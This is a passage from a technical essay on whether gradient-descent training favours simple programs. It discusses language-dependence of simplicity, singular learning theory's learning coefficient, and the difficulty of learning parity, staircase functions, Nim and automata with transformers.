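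Musat's theorem also does not extend the random-weights argument to all programs. Musat considered ever larger looped networks with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, small-norm networks become vanishingly rare. If that number stays finite, almost all the networks never output anything. Musat leaves open whether networks with many non-zero weights favour short programs for some other reason.

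### Simple in which language?

All these results depend on the language chosen to measure simplicity. Sterkenburg argues that this choice could make the claim that networks prefer simple solutions empty. One can turn any probability distribution into a code by giving each outcome of probability P a codeword about −log₂ P bits long. Likely outcomes then have short codewords, so every predictor favours outcomes that are simple in its own language. In the earlier example, even a learner that expected f(0) = 9 would be choosing the simplest rule if its language had a one-word name for that cubic.

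The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity is the invariance theorem. Any universal computer can simulate any other, so the complexities they assign differ by at most the length of a translation program. As strings get longer, this fixed difference becomes negligible. But Sterkenburg points out that for any particular string, one can choose a second computer that makes the difference as large as one likes. If the translation program is 1,000 bits long, the rule that is simpler on one computer, at 50 bits against 500, can be the more complex one on the other.

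This is a serious problem for the random-weights experiments, because 128 bits are enough to specify any function of seven yes-or-no inputs, and the invariance theorem is uninformative about objects that small. Musat's theorem avoids the problem only because it concerns the limit of high complexity. It holds for every universal computer, so it cannot be used to predict which of two short rules a network will favour.

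Sterkenburg applies the objection to Mingard and colleagues. He finds it interesting that random networks favour functions that a popular compression method can shorten, and that this bias suits real data. But he doubts that the compression measure can meaningfully stand in for a universal standard of simplicity. Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't depend on such a standard, because it follows from giving every program some weight, however one describes the weighting. Sterkenburg recommends asking which kinds of data suit the networks' bias and which don't.

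He is right about the word "simple", but the experiments do support the claim that these networks prefer functions with low complexity by the Lempel–Ziv measure and several similar ones. Lempel–Ziv compression existed long before anyone measured these networks, and the networks could have favoured functions that it compresses badly. Large weights in tanh networks did weaken the preference, and generalisation got worse, as predicted. The experiments don't support the same claim about all efficient programs, since parity has a short program but seems complex by some of those measures.

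### Accessibility in place of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity depends on the language. They propose replacing simplicity with accessibility, which is how few bits a learner needs to locate something, given the information it already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long when written out in full, shorter as a compressed file, and shorter still as a command that downloads it. Someone who has memorised the play needs only its title. Ebtekar and colleagues call the learner's existing information its vantage point and represent it as a universal computer with access to a store of data q. Any programming language the learner already has is in q, so using it takes very few bits.

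They then prove a guarantee for Solomonoff induction with access to q. Its total loss on data x exceeds that of any rival predictor p by at most

log₂ [M(x given q and p) / M(x given q)]

plus a constant that depends only on the universal computer. M is the probability that Solomonoff induction assigns to x, with access either to q alone or to the rival's code as well. The expression therefore measures how much the rival's code reveals about the data beyond what q already contains.

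This improves on the older guarantee, which depends on the length of the rival's program. If a rival's code contains a million random bits unrelated to the data, the older bound allows it to lead by about a million bits, while the new one allows almost no lead. A rival with next year's sports results in its code can still win, but its lead is limited to the information its code already contains about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information.

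In the example with 19 numbers, a learner can settle on f(x) = x after seeing only that f(4) = 4. It can't single out the cubic until it has seen all three observations, unless it already has equivalent information. A language with a one-word name for the cubic is suspect for the same reason, since whoever devised it probably built information from the data into its vocabulary.

This answers part of Sterkenburg's objection by giving a principled reason to reject languages tailored to the data and explaining why a learner need not worry about rivals that it could never have built. But it doesn't settle whether neural networks favour accessible solutions. That claim requires first specifying the vantage point of an untrained network, and Ebtekar and colleagues suggest only that it may include common computing operations. If researchers infer the vantage point from the solutions that networks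 reach, any bias will count as a preference for accessibility, so the claim will again be empty.

The guarantee also allows unlimited computing time, so accessibility in this sense does not distinguish efficient programs from those too slow to be practical. Ebtekar and colleagues leave time-limited versions to future work.

Their reply is therefore a good argument that a learner should have such a bias, but the evidence that networks have it still comes largely from experiments like those with random weights. A stronger test would begin with a short list of operations that an architecture can implement easily. Researchers would then look for pairs of functions that fit the same training data and have equal Lempel–Ziv complexity but need programs of different lengths when written in those operations. If the strong claim is right, trained networks will usually compute the function with the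 shorter program.

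## What a program in continuous weights could be

According to the strong claim, training favors simple programs, which makes sense only if a network's weights determine which program it runs. In ordinary software, the list of instructions determines the program. Replacing an addition with a subtraction gives a different program, and there is nothing halfway between the two. Weights, however, are continuous, and changing any one of them by a millionth hardly changes the network's function. *Deep learning as program synthesis* calls this mismatch the representation problem.

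### Where one program becomes another

Furman imagines a path through weight space from a network whose program includes a subroutine to one whose program lacks it. The function changes gradually along the path, so it is hard to say where the subroutine disappears. Suppose the subroutine is a single hidden unit whose outgoing weight c shrinks from 1 to 0. The unit has half its original effect at c = 0.5 and almost none at c = 0.001, and any cut-off between these values for when the subroutine is gone would be arbitrary.

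A quantity can change smoothly and still cross a sharp boundary, as a temperature does when it rises through zero, so Furman's conclusion that smoothness seems to rule out a sharp boundary is slightly too strong. In this example c = 0 is special because the unit's incoming weights then have no effect. But training will almost never set a weight to exactly zero, and a network with c = 0.000001 behaves almost identically, so a useful definition also has to cover networks close to such a boundary. Furman says the program view needs a geometric theory of a "space of programs", and that no such theory exists yet.

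### Weights, effective program and function

One option is to speak of simple functions instead of programs. The commenter who pointed out that generalisation is a property of the function made a good case for this. Any network is already a program, but one with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits to write down, whatever it has learned. Networks with the same layout therefore have the same program length, even though the functions they compute differ in complexity. In Solomonoff induction it matters little whether we speak of programs or functions, because a function's complexity is the length of its shortest program. The commenter suggested weighting each function by how often random weights compute it, as the random-weights experiments do.

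Furman answered that the weights determine an effective program, which in turn determines the function. Two networks with the same number of weights can have very different effective programs if many weights in one of them do nothing or duplicate each other. He also objected that calling a function simple means only that a short program for it exists. Gradient descent is local, so it cannot use that program unless the network is already close to it.

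A network with two weights is enough to show the difference. Let its output be

f(x) = w₁w₂x

and suppose the right answer is x. If both weights are 0, the output is always 0. If w₁ is 0 and w₂ is 1, the output is also always 0, so the two networks have the same function and the same loss. The slope of the output is w₂x for the first weight and w₁x for the second. With weights (0, 1), gradient descent raises w₁ and the network learns. With weights (0, 0), both slopes are zero and it never moves.

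The example proves that the function alone does not determine what happens in training, but not that we need a level between the function and the weights, since the weights already contain all the relevant information. The effective program is useful only if it groups many settings of the weights and lets us predict how they will behave. The commenter understood why the distinction mattered but maintained that the core claim is about which functions networks learn.

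### Directions that change nothing

Furman's proposal starts with dead neurons, which are hidden units that output zero on every input. Changing a dead neuron's outgoing weights has no effect on the function the network computes. A network with 100 hidden units, 40 of them dead, acts like a network with 60. The network's effective size therefore depends on its weights, which allows training to add or remove a subroutine. Duplicate units have a similar effect. If two units have the same incoming weights, raising one's outgoing weight and lowering the other's by the same amount doesn't change the function.

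These are examples of degeneracy. A degenerate direction v in weight space is one for which

slope of f(x) in direction v = 0, for every input x

so a small move in that direction leaves the function unchanged to first order. In the network with two weights, both directions are degenerate at (0, 0). At (0, 1), only a change in w₂ is.

Knowing only that a network is degenerate tells researchers little about it. If a unit replaces negative totals with zero, doubling its incoming weights and any constant term while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Networks made of such units are therefore degenerate at every setting of their weights, whatever they have learned. Researchers need to measure how degenerate a network is to distinguish one effective program from another.

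### The free energy

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, provides such a measure. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting of the weights, called the prior, and multiplies each one by exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ(w) is the average log loss of the weights w on n examples. Adding up the results over a region of weight space gives the region's evidence. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of the evidence, so a region whose free energy is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable.

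Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, state Watanabe's formula for large n:

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that does not grow with n

- n is the number of examples.
- L is the average loss on those examples of the best weights in the region.
- λ is the learning coefficient, which is smaller when the best weights are more degenerate.
- m is the multiplicity, a whole number that makes a smaller correction.

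The logarithms are natural, so one unit of loss is about 1.44 bits. In an ordinary statistical model without degeneracy, λ is half the number of parameters, so it can serve as a measure of how many parameters are effectively in use.

The formula comes from measuring volumes. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, give the result it depends on. The volume of weights whose expected loss is within ε of the best shrinks like

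ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

as ε approaches zero. With n examples, a learner cannot reliably detect differences in loss much smaller than 1/n. Setting ε to 1/n and taking minus the logarithm gives the two terms with λ and m.

Suppose the excess loss near a solution is w₁² + w₂², so changing either weight from its value at the solution raises the loss. The weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a disc of area πε. This area is proportional to ε, with no logarithmic factor, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

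Near another solution the excess loss is w₁²w₂². This is the loss of the network f(x) = w₁w₂x when the right answer is always 0 and x² averages 1. It is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best solutions form a cross. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area within ε of the best is

4√ε × (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

which gives λ = ½ and m = 2.

With 10,000 examples, log n is about 9.2 and log log n is about 2.2. The penalty is 9.2 for the first solution and 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4 for the second, degenerate one. If both fit the data equally well, the degenerate solution is about 900 times as probable according to the formula. Calculated directly with ε = 0.0001, the disc covers 0.008 per cent of the square and the cross covers 5.6 per cent, a ratio of about 700. The two ratios differ because of constants that the formula leaves in the remainder.

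A degenerate solution can be favored even if it fits slightly worse. The table gives the loss per example at which the two solutions are equally favored.

| Examples | Penalty for w₁² + w₂² | Penalty for w₁²w₂² | Extra loss per example that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 2.4 | 0.00068 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 4.3 | 0.0000095 |

With few examples, a crude but degenerate solution can therefore have most of the probability, and a more accurate one becomes more probable as the data accumulate. Murfet and Troiani (2025) point out in *Programs as Singularities* that even a program that is wrong on some inputs can temporarily be more probable than a correct one in this way.

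The formula depends on conditions that many real networks do not meet. One is that the model's log probabilities are analytic in the weights, meaning that near any point a power series describes them exactly. A unit that replaces negative totals with zero has a kink, which breaks this condition. The standard dead neuron therefore illustrates degeneracy well, but in a kind of network that the theorem doesn't strictly cover. Smooth units such as tanh avoid this problem.

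### A space of programs

An early attempt to connect this geometry with programs was *Spaces of programs and synthesis*, by the mathematician Daniel Murfet (dmurfet, 2018). Murfet observed that mathematics has a good theory of programs but no theory of how to find them by gradual improvement. The calculus of variations, which finds the function that minimises some quantity, does not supply one, because an algorithm is not a function.

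The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that programs are unlike familiar physical devices because changing a single bit can have drastic consequences, and that in computing, small changes would never correspond to small effects. In his notes, Murfet disagrees and gives two cases where "space of programs" means more than a set of programs. One is neural networks, where each setting of the weights gives an algorithm for computing outputs. The other is a family of probabilistic programs from linear logic, a formal system that keeps track of how often a computation uses each input. In both cases, one can differentiate the algorithm itself and use the result to calculate the slope of the loss.

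The notes contain no theorem about trained networks. They also do not address the representation problem for networks, because they count every setting of the weights as a separate algorithm. Two networks with different weights would count as different algorithms even if both added numbers by the same trigonometric method. Murfet also admitted that the older techniques had worked for some short programs but failed for large ones, and that the new approaches had not yet gone much further.

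### Programs that a machine can misread

Murfet and Troiani developed the linear-logic case into a detailed theory of Turing machines. A Turing machine follows a table of rules. For each state and each symbol the machine might read in it, the table gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. A universal machine can run any such table by reading it from a description tape.

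In their version, each time the universal machine looks up an entry in the description, it gets a wrong value with some probability, which may differ between entries. These probabilities are continuous and take the place of weights. An ordinary program is the point where they are all zero. This answers Dijkstra's objection, because a small change now makes the machine misread an entry, say, once in a million look-ups, which hardly affects its output. Replacing the entry outright takes a large change.

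The shape of the loss around a correct program depends on which misreadings matter. Let wᵢ be the probability of misreading i, and let gᵢ(x) be the number of places in the run on input x where that misreading alone would change the answer. When the probabilities are small, the chance of a wrong answer on x is about Σ wᵢgᵢ(x). To leading order, the excess loss then behaves like

average over inputs x of (Σ wᵢgᵢ(x))²

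up to a constant factor. A misreading that never changes an answer gives a direction with no curvature. If two misreadings do the same damage on every input, only their total matters at this order.

Murfet and Troiani worked this out for a machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. The table has six rules, which allow 30 misreadings. They ran the machine for two steps on the six strings with one or two letters. 24 of the misreadings never changed the answer on their own. For example, once the machine has found an A, it doesn't matter what it writes on the tape. But if it misreads the rule that keeps it in the accepting state when it sees an A, it can get all three strings that begin with A wrong. The effects of the other six misreadings overlap, so the loss curves in only four of the 30 directions.

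Other features of a program, such as branching, appear in the geometry. Suppose a program sorts its inputs into two kinds and has separate rules for each. A misreading in one branch can't affect inputs that go to the other, so gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) is zero for every input when i and j belong to different branches. This leaves a block of zeros in the matrix of second derivatives.

The paper also proves a bound for programs that tolerate errors. If only d kinds of misreading can occur, and the program still gives the right answer after any C of them, then

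λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

For the 24 harmless misreadings, d is 24 and C is 1, so λ is at most 6. Without tolerance, the bound would be 12. The bound applies only to a model in which the other misreadings are impossible. If every misreading is possible, an error in the last change of state can make the answer wrong, and no later step can correct it.

According to Murfet and Troiani, two programs that compute the same function can have different geometries, so a Bayesian learner can prefer one to the other. This supports Furman's three levels. Murfet and Troiani's comparison of two machines for the same task is less helpful, because it covers only one misreading, for which the geometry is the same.

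The worked example differs greatly from a trained network. Its program has six rules and runs for two steps, and the program's geometry depends on the choice of universal machine, the type of noise and the time limit. The argument also derives the geometry from a known program, whereas researchers studying a network would have to infer the program from the geometry. Many programs could have the same λ, so measuring it would not identify the program. Murfet and Troiani offer the extension to neural networks as a hypothesis.

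### Compression in language models

Urdshals and colleagues came much closer to real systems by studying the Pythia family of language models, including one with 6.9 billion parameters. In their theorem, a sender first describes a model and then sends the data in a code based on that model's predictions. The description can be short if many settings of the weights predict almost equally well, because the sender only has to specify a region that contains them. In the worked example with 10,000 data points, specifying the disc takes about 14 bits and the cross about 4.

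For n independent examples from a source that the model can match exactly, the theorem provides a code whose extra length, compared with a code based on the true source, is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that does not grow with n

This gives the learning coefficient a meaning as a description length. The theorem does not require the weights to contain an algorithm.

The researchers compressed Pythia models at different stages of training and recorded how far each could be compressed before its loss rose by a fixed amount. Their methods included quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights with the product of smaller ones. Models with larger estimated learning coefficients were generally harder to compress. For quantisation, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

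The researchers regard this as an independent check on their estimates, which is valuable because nobody knows the true learning coefficient of a large transformer. But it is not fully independent, because the quantisation test and the learning coefficient both measure how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. A strong correlation between them is therefore reassuring but not very surprising. The results suggest that the theory can describe real language models, but they don't show whether a compressible model has learned a procedure, a smooth curve or a set of heuristics.

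### Solomonoff induction and the learning coefficient

Troiani and Murfet connected λ with Solomonoff's sum over all programs. They designed a program that imitates a Bayesian learner. It uses random bits to choose the weights, then more random bits to generate data from the resulting model.

The program chooses a cell of weight space and uses the weights at its centre, because choosing exact weights would take infinitely many bits. It moves to smaller cells as it generates more data. In an example with two weights, it generates the first symbol from the centre of the whole square, the second from the centre of a quarter of it and the third from the centre of a sixty-fourth. The cells shrink fast enough that using the centre changes the log probability of outcome number t by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64, so the program's probability for any data is within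 a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian evidence.

This program is one of those in Solomonoff's sum, so M(x) is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the program gives to x. For independent examples from one source, it follows that

−log M(x) ≤ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that does not grow with n

The remainder includes the length of the program and its description of the model. With a lot of data, Solomonoff induction therefore does at least about as well as a Bayesian learner using any one such model, and λ determines how much the bound allows for learning the weights.

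But this is only an upper bound, and a short program can give a much lower one. Suppose a model has a λ of 1,000 and a multiplicity of 1. With 10,000 examples, its penalty is about 9,200 nats, or 13,300 bits. If a 500-bit program reproduces the model with its best weights built in, the older guarantee limits the penalty to about 500 bits, however many examples there are. Solomonoff induction can therefore predict well with a model that has a large λ, so the theorem does not establish that a low λ means a short program.

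The result also does not establish the strong claim. It places Bayesian learning inside Solomonoff induction, whereas the strong claim requires ordinary training to approximate Solomonoff induction. The theorem is purely mathematical and involves no trained network. It assumes that the model is computable and that every outcome always has a fixed minimum probability. The bound with λ also requires independent examples, and successive words of a text are not independent.

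### Whether "degenerate" means "simple"

Bayesian learning favours small learning coefficients (λ), but Furman himself warns that calling this a preference for simplicity can become a tautology. If "simple" means only "has a small λ", the claim restates Watanabe's formula and adds no information about programs.

Even in a network with a single weight, λ can change while the length of the shortest program stays practically the same. Suppose the network's output is wx and the right answer is always 0. The loss is proportional to w², so λ is ½. If an engineer rewrites the network so that its output is w³x, it can still compute exactly the same functions, and the zero function has practically the same shortest program as before. But the loss becomes proportional to w⁶, and λ falls to one sixth. With 10,000 examples, the penalty drops from 4.6 to 1.5. The size of λ therefore depends partly on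 how the engineer built the network, much as program length depends on the programming language.

Error correction may also lower a program's λ while making it longer, because rules that detect and repair mistakes could make the program more tolerant of misreadings. Murfet and Troiani say this depends on which errors are possible, including errors in the added rules.

A reader of Furman's essay suggested that "robustness" might be a more accurate word than "simplicity". Furman largely agreed, reasoning that a solution is robust when many settings of the weights carry out the same effective computation, so the weights don't need to be finely tuned. Robustness is also the better description of λ. The Pythia experiments connect it with the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is different from the length of the shortest program. A direct test would take several networks that compute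 the same function by known procedures of different lengths, measure λ for each and check whether the shorter procedures have smaller values.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Watanabe's formula describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns probability to every setting of the weights at once. Gradient descent follows a single path and might never come near the regions with the lowest free energy. Furman thinks degeneracy affects gradient descent in another way, because the slope of the loss is zero in degenerate directions and small in nearly degenerate ones, so a network that reaches a degenerate region has difficulty leaving. He expects this to favour the same solutions that are favoured in Bayesian learning for their larger volume.

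The cross-shaped loss w₁²w₂² shows that the two preferences need not match. A Bayesian learner gives extra probability to the centre of the cross, where both weights are zero. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant. If it starts at (1, 0.5), this difference stays at 0.75, so training ends at about (0.87, 0), on one arm of the cross. That point has the same λ as the centre but a multiplicity of 1, so its penalty with 10,000 examples is 4.6, compared with 2.4 at the centre. Noise or weight decay could then move the weights towards the centre, but the free energy formula does not describe either effect.

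A region that is hard to leave can also hinder learning. The network f(x) = w₁w₂x is as degenerate as it can be when both weights are zero, and gradient descent keeps them at zero even when the target function is x. A Bayesian learner with enough data would give that region almost no probability, because its loss is high.

The random-weights experiments give some support to the Bayesian account, since training and random sampling tended to favour the same functions. But they counted functions, so they cannot show whether training prefers one effective program over another that computes the same function. When asked whether networks favour the functions that random weights are most likely to compute, Furman guessed there was a good chance that this was about 80 per cent of the explanation. He accepts that the rest depends on how gradient descent learns, because a Bayesian learner with unlimited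 computing time can find some functions, such as pseudorandom ones, that gradient descent will practically never reach.

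## Which programs gradient descent can find

Training may never find a program that fits the data perfectly, even if that program is short and fast. The clearest examples come from cryptography. A pseudorandom function is a fast procedure that depends on a secret key, which might be 128 bits long. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from random bits. The whole program is still short by any ordinary measure, since it consists of a short public algorithm and the key.

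If gradient descent could learn pseudorandom functions in a reasonable time, it could be used to tell them apart from random functions, which by definition no efficient test can do. An attacker would train a network on some inputs and outputs, then check its predictions on new inputs. If the outputs were truly random bits, the network would be right about half the time, so higher accuracy would show that the function was pseudorandom. Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on them.

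A Bayesian learner with unlimited computing time would need very little data. Each wrong key has an even chance of matching each new one-bit output, so 200 outputs would almost certainly eliminate every key but the right one. But there are so many keys that a machine testing a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years to try them all.

The strong claim is therefore false if "all efficient programs" is meant literally. Except in the case of parity, its defenders can fairly reply that no practical learner could find these programs, so gradient descent is no worse than any other method.

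### Why parity gives no signal

In the hidden parity problem, each input has n bits, and the answer is whether k of them contain an odd or even number of 1s. The learner isn't told which k bits matter. If the answers contain no errors, the learner can find these bits efficiently with Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations. Each example gives one equation about which bits matter, and with 50 bits, slightly more than 50 random examples are usually enough.

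Gradient descent works by improving partial answers, but on this task a partly correct answer does no better than chance. Suppose the target is the parity of hidden bits 1, 2 and 3, and the current guess is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 4. The guess is right whenever bits 3 and 4 are equal, which is half the time. A guess with none of the right bits is also right half the time, so comparing their accuracy does not help identify the closer one.

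Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a theorem about slopes. Choose a target at random from a collection H of functions, no two of which are correlated. At any fixed setting of the weights, the variance of the loss's slopes from one target to another satisfies

variance ≤ G² / |H|

where |H| is the number of functions and G limits the typical size of the slopes of the network's output. The slopes depend on the target only through its correlation with patterns that the weights determine. One pattern cannot correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions, so the average signal shrinks as the collection grows. The table applies this to hidden parities with 50 input bits.

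| Hidden bits k | Possible subsets | Bits needed to name the subset | Limit on the typical signal, as a share of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | 14 | 1/140 |
| 10 | about 10 billion | 33 | 1/100,000 |
| 20 | about 47 trillion | 45 | 1/7,000,000 |

Going from three hidden bits to ten adds only about 19 bits to the program, but it multiplies the number of candidates by half a million, because each extra bit of program length doubles that number. The same doubling makes it impractical to search through programs one by one.

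Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on parities of randomly chosen subsets of the input bits, and learning became harder as the number of input bits grew. At about 30 bits, accuracy did not rise above chance in a reasonable training time. The networks were wide enough to represent all of these parities, and the theorem applies to any architecture, so a larger network would not have removed the problem. Training failed because the gradients contained almost no information about the target, not because it was stuck in a poor local minimum.

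A commenter on *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* points out that such limits require no unproven assumption, unlike the argument from pseudorandom functions. They do assume that the learner sees each gradient with a small error. The difficulty also applies to parity functions as a collection, since a suitable network can learn the parity of any subset known in advance.

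### Progress during the plateau

Gradient descent can learn small parities. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network on problems with n = 10, 20 or 30 input bits and k = 2, 3 or 4 hidden bits. With a suitable step size, every kind solved every problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. Any method that learns only from slightly noisy averages over the data faces a lower limit of the same general form.

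In most runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues found several pieces of evidence against the explanation that training searches blindly until it gets lucky. A blind search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some of their million runs should have finished unusually early, but none did. Runs with the same starting weights took similar times even when they saw different examples. Widening the network also helped much less than it would if each unit were guessing independently.

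Their explanation begins with the average slopes at the start of training. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, parity is a product. For a single unit whose incoming weights are all 1, the slope for a weight on a relevant bit depends on how well a majority vote of the inputs correlates with the parity of the other k − 1 hidden bits. For an irrelevant bit, the slope depends on the vote's correlation with a parity of k + 1 bits, which is usually weaker. With five inputs and two hidden bits, the slopes are about 0.19 in size for the two relevant weights and 0.06 for the other three. Training slowly amplifies this difference long before it affects accuracy, and the researchers could track this by measuring how far the weights had moved.

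With k hidden bits among n inputs, the difference shrinks to about n^(−(k−1)/2) as n grows, so detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. For 50 inputs, that is about 125,000 examples with four hidden bits and 2 quadrillion with ten. The signal that gradient descent follows is therefore too weak to be useful when k is large.

The small cases still support the program view. No fixed kernel of comparable size can fit all these parities, so the smaller networks must have learned which bits mattered, which a lazy network cannot do. It is an open question whether ordinary tasks such as understanding language contain subproblems like parity, and Barak and colleagues leave it for later work.

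### When one part makes the next reachable

Adding easier pieces to a target can make it much quicker to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare these two functions of inputs that are each +1 or −1:

x₁x₂x₃x₄

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

With bits written as ±1, the product x₁x₂x₃x₄ is a parity of four bits, and training has to find all four at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ is called a staircase. Its first term makes the output correlate with x₁ alone, so the network can find that bit easily. Once the network responds to x₁, the term x₁x₂ is no harder to detect than a single bit, and the same holds for each later term once the network has learned the one before it.

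Abbe and colleagues measure the difference by the "leap". Arrange a function's terms in the order that keeps the largest jump as small as possible, where a jump is the number of new variables that a term introduces. The leap is the largest jump that remains. It is 4 for the single product and 1 for the staircase. They conjecture that ordinary networks with d inputs need about

d^(max(leap − 1, 1)) steps

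apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on the desired accuracy. With 100 inputs, this gives on the order of a million steps for the product of four variables and 100 for the staircase. A product of eight variables would take about 10¹⁴ steps. Adding the product of the first four to the target reduces this to about a million.

The staircase takes longer to write down than its last term, yet training finds it far sooner. Program length alone is therefore not enough to predict which solutions gradient descent reaches. Its success depends more on whether parts of the program improve the predictions before the rest is in place.

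In one experiment, a network with 100 inputs was trained to compute the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 variables. The error fell in drops with plateaus between them, as the network learned one term after another. On each plateau, the weights were near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction.

The general formula remains a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for a restricted family of functions and networks with one hidden layer. Their proof assumes normally distributed inputs, layers trained separately, a fixed number of relevant variables, and a fresh example at every step. The conjecture excludes some exceptional choices of coefficients. It also excludes specially built networks, because a network can be designed so that its training imitates any efficient learning algorithm. Claims that gradient descent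 cannot learn a function therefore apply only to networks with fairly ordinary layouts and starting weights.

### Supplying the intermediate answers

Engineers can also provide the missing steps in the training data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks k small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down. The target was the parity of the slopes. One part of the network scored each image, and a second part combined the scores.

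Trained only on the final answer, the network learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When its first part also received labels for which way each line sloped, the whole network reached a good solution within 2,500 steps, including for larger numbers of images. The network and the correct program were the same in both cases. The extra labels helped because they gave each part a training signal that didn't depend on the other parts already working.

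This affects the argument from depth, which used functions such as sawtooths that deep networks represent far more compactly than shallow ones. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) cites an earlier result that gradient descent fails on certain fractal data when every shallow network does no better than chance. But it also proves that, for some kinds of data, training one layer at a time learns functions that shallow networks cannot express efficiently.

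Gradient descent can sometimes assemble parts, such as layers, that are not useful on their own. Barak and colleagues found a parity problem on which training one layer at a time never beat chance, while training all the layers together came close to perfect accuracy. But the amount of computation gradient descent needs on parity suggests that it can do this only for small groups of parts.

### Nim

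In the game of Nim, a system that learns from its own play must learn a parity rule. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, and every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, the player to move can force a win.

With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 written in binary, the units column has five 1s and the eights column has one, so the first player can win. Removing the whole heap of 9 leaves an even number of 1s in every column. A few lines of code can play perfectly this way with any number of heaps.

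Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained a system to play Nim, modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A value network predicts the winner from each position, a policy network suggests moves, and a search uses both to look ahead. The value network was 90 per cent accurate with five heaps and a little over 60 per cent accurate with six. With seven, its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, and the policy network's first choice was hardly better than a random move.

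Zhou and Riis attribute the system's poor play to the difficulty of learning parity, but self-play also adds errors to the training data. The system labels each position by who went on to win, and early games are close to random, so many labels are wrong. Gaussian elimination fails when even a few labels are wrong, and researchers believe that every method is slow to learn hidden parities from noisy data. The accuracy figures alone do not distinguish between the two causes. The networks were also small, so the study is better evidence that a short program can be hard to find than of where the limit lies for larger systems.

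An agent can also win without learning the general rule. Zhou and Riis describe a board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. Taking both counters from the heap of two wins, because every later move removes exactly one heap. An agent can memorise that opening and never lose from the starting position, yet be unable to judge other positions on the same board. Winning a game is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the program behind it.

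### A fixed number of layers

Other programs are out of reach because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before producing an output. Many simple programs take one step per symbol. For example, a finite automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer can often get the same result with far fewer layers. Each symbol corresponds to a rule that maps the old state to a new one, and two rules can be combined into one. For a sequence of 1,024 symbols, the network can repeatedly combine neighbouring rules in pairs until one rule remains after ten rounds. Some automata need even fewer layers. For parity, a network can count all the 1s at once and then check whether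 the total is odd.

These shortcuts are proper algorithms up to the length they were built for. But the transformers that Bingbin Liu and colleagues trained often failed on longer sequences, or when the proportion of 1s changed. A network that learned which counts of 1s are odd from examples with about 20 of them won't necessarily be right about 35, whereas the automaton's own program would be. The same pressure towards parallel rules applied to Othello-GPT.

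William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a more general limit. In a single pass, a transformer with limited numerical precision can compute only what is possible for circuits with a fixed number of layers, whose gates can each take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Complexity theorists generally believe that such circuits cannot track arbitrarily long series of rearrangements of five objects, though a short program can do so by updating the arrangement after each step.

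The earlier result that networks can imitate Boolean circuits still holds, because it allows the network to get deeper as the problem gets larger. It does not mean that one trained transformer can run every efficient program on inputs of every length.

### Writing out the steps

A language model can get around this limit by writing intermediate results, because it reads each one back before producing the next. To track a state through 1,000 symbols, it can write down the state after each symbol, so each pass needs to compute only one update. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time if the number of steps they may write grows polynomially with the length of the input. The program then uses both the weights and the text, as it did when Astra kept notes in the ARC games.

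Written steps can also make a program easier to learn. Suppose a network must learn the parity of ten hidden bits among 50, and its training data include the running parity after each new bit. The first result depends on one of only 1,225 pairs of bits, and each later result combines the previous one with one of at most 48 remaining bits. None of these bits is hard to find, but with only the final answer, the network must find the right set of ten among about 10 billion. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2024 that a simple one-layer transformer can learn parity efficiently when its training includes intermediate results of this kind.

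The data still have to contain useful steps. A language model's training text includes some, because people write out many calculations and arguments. A model rewarded only for its final answer may face the original search again, unless it already produces helpful steps some of the time.

### Programs that extend to longer inputs

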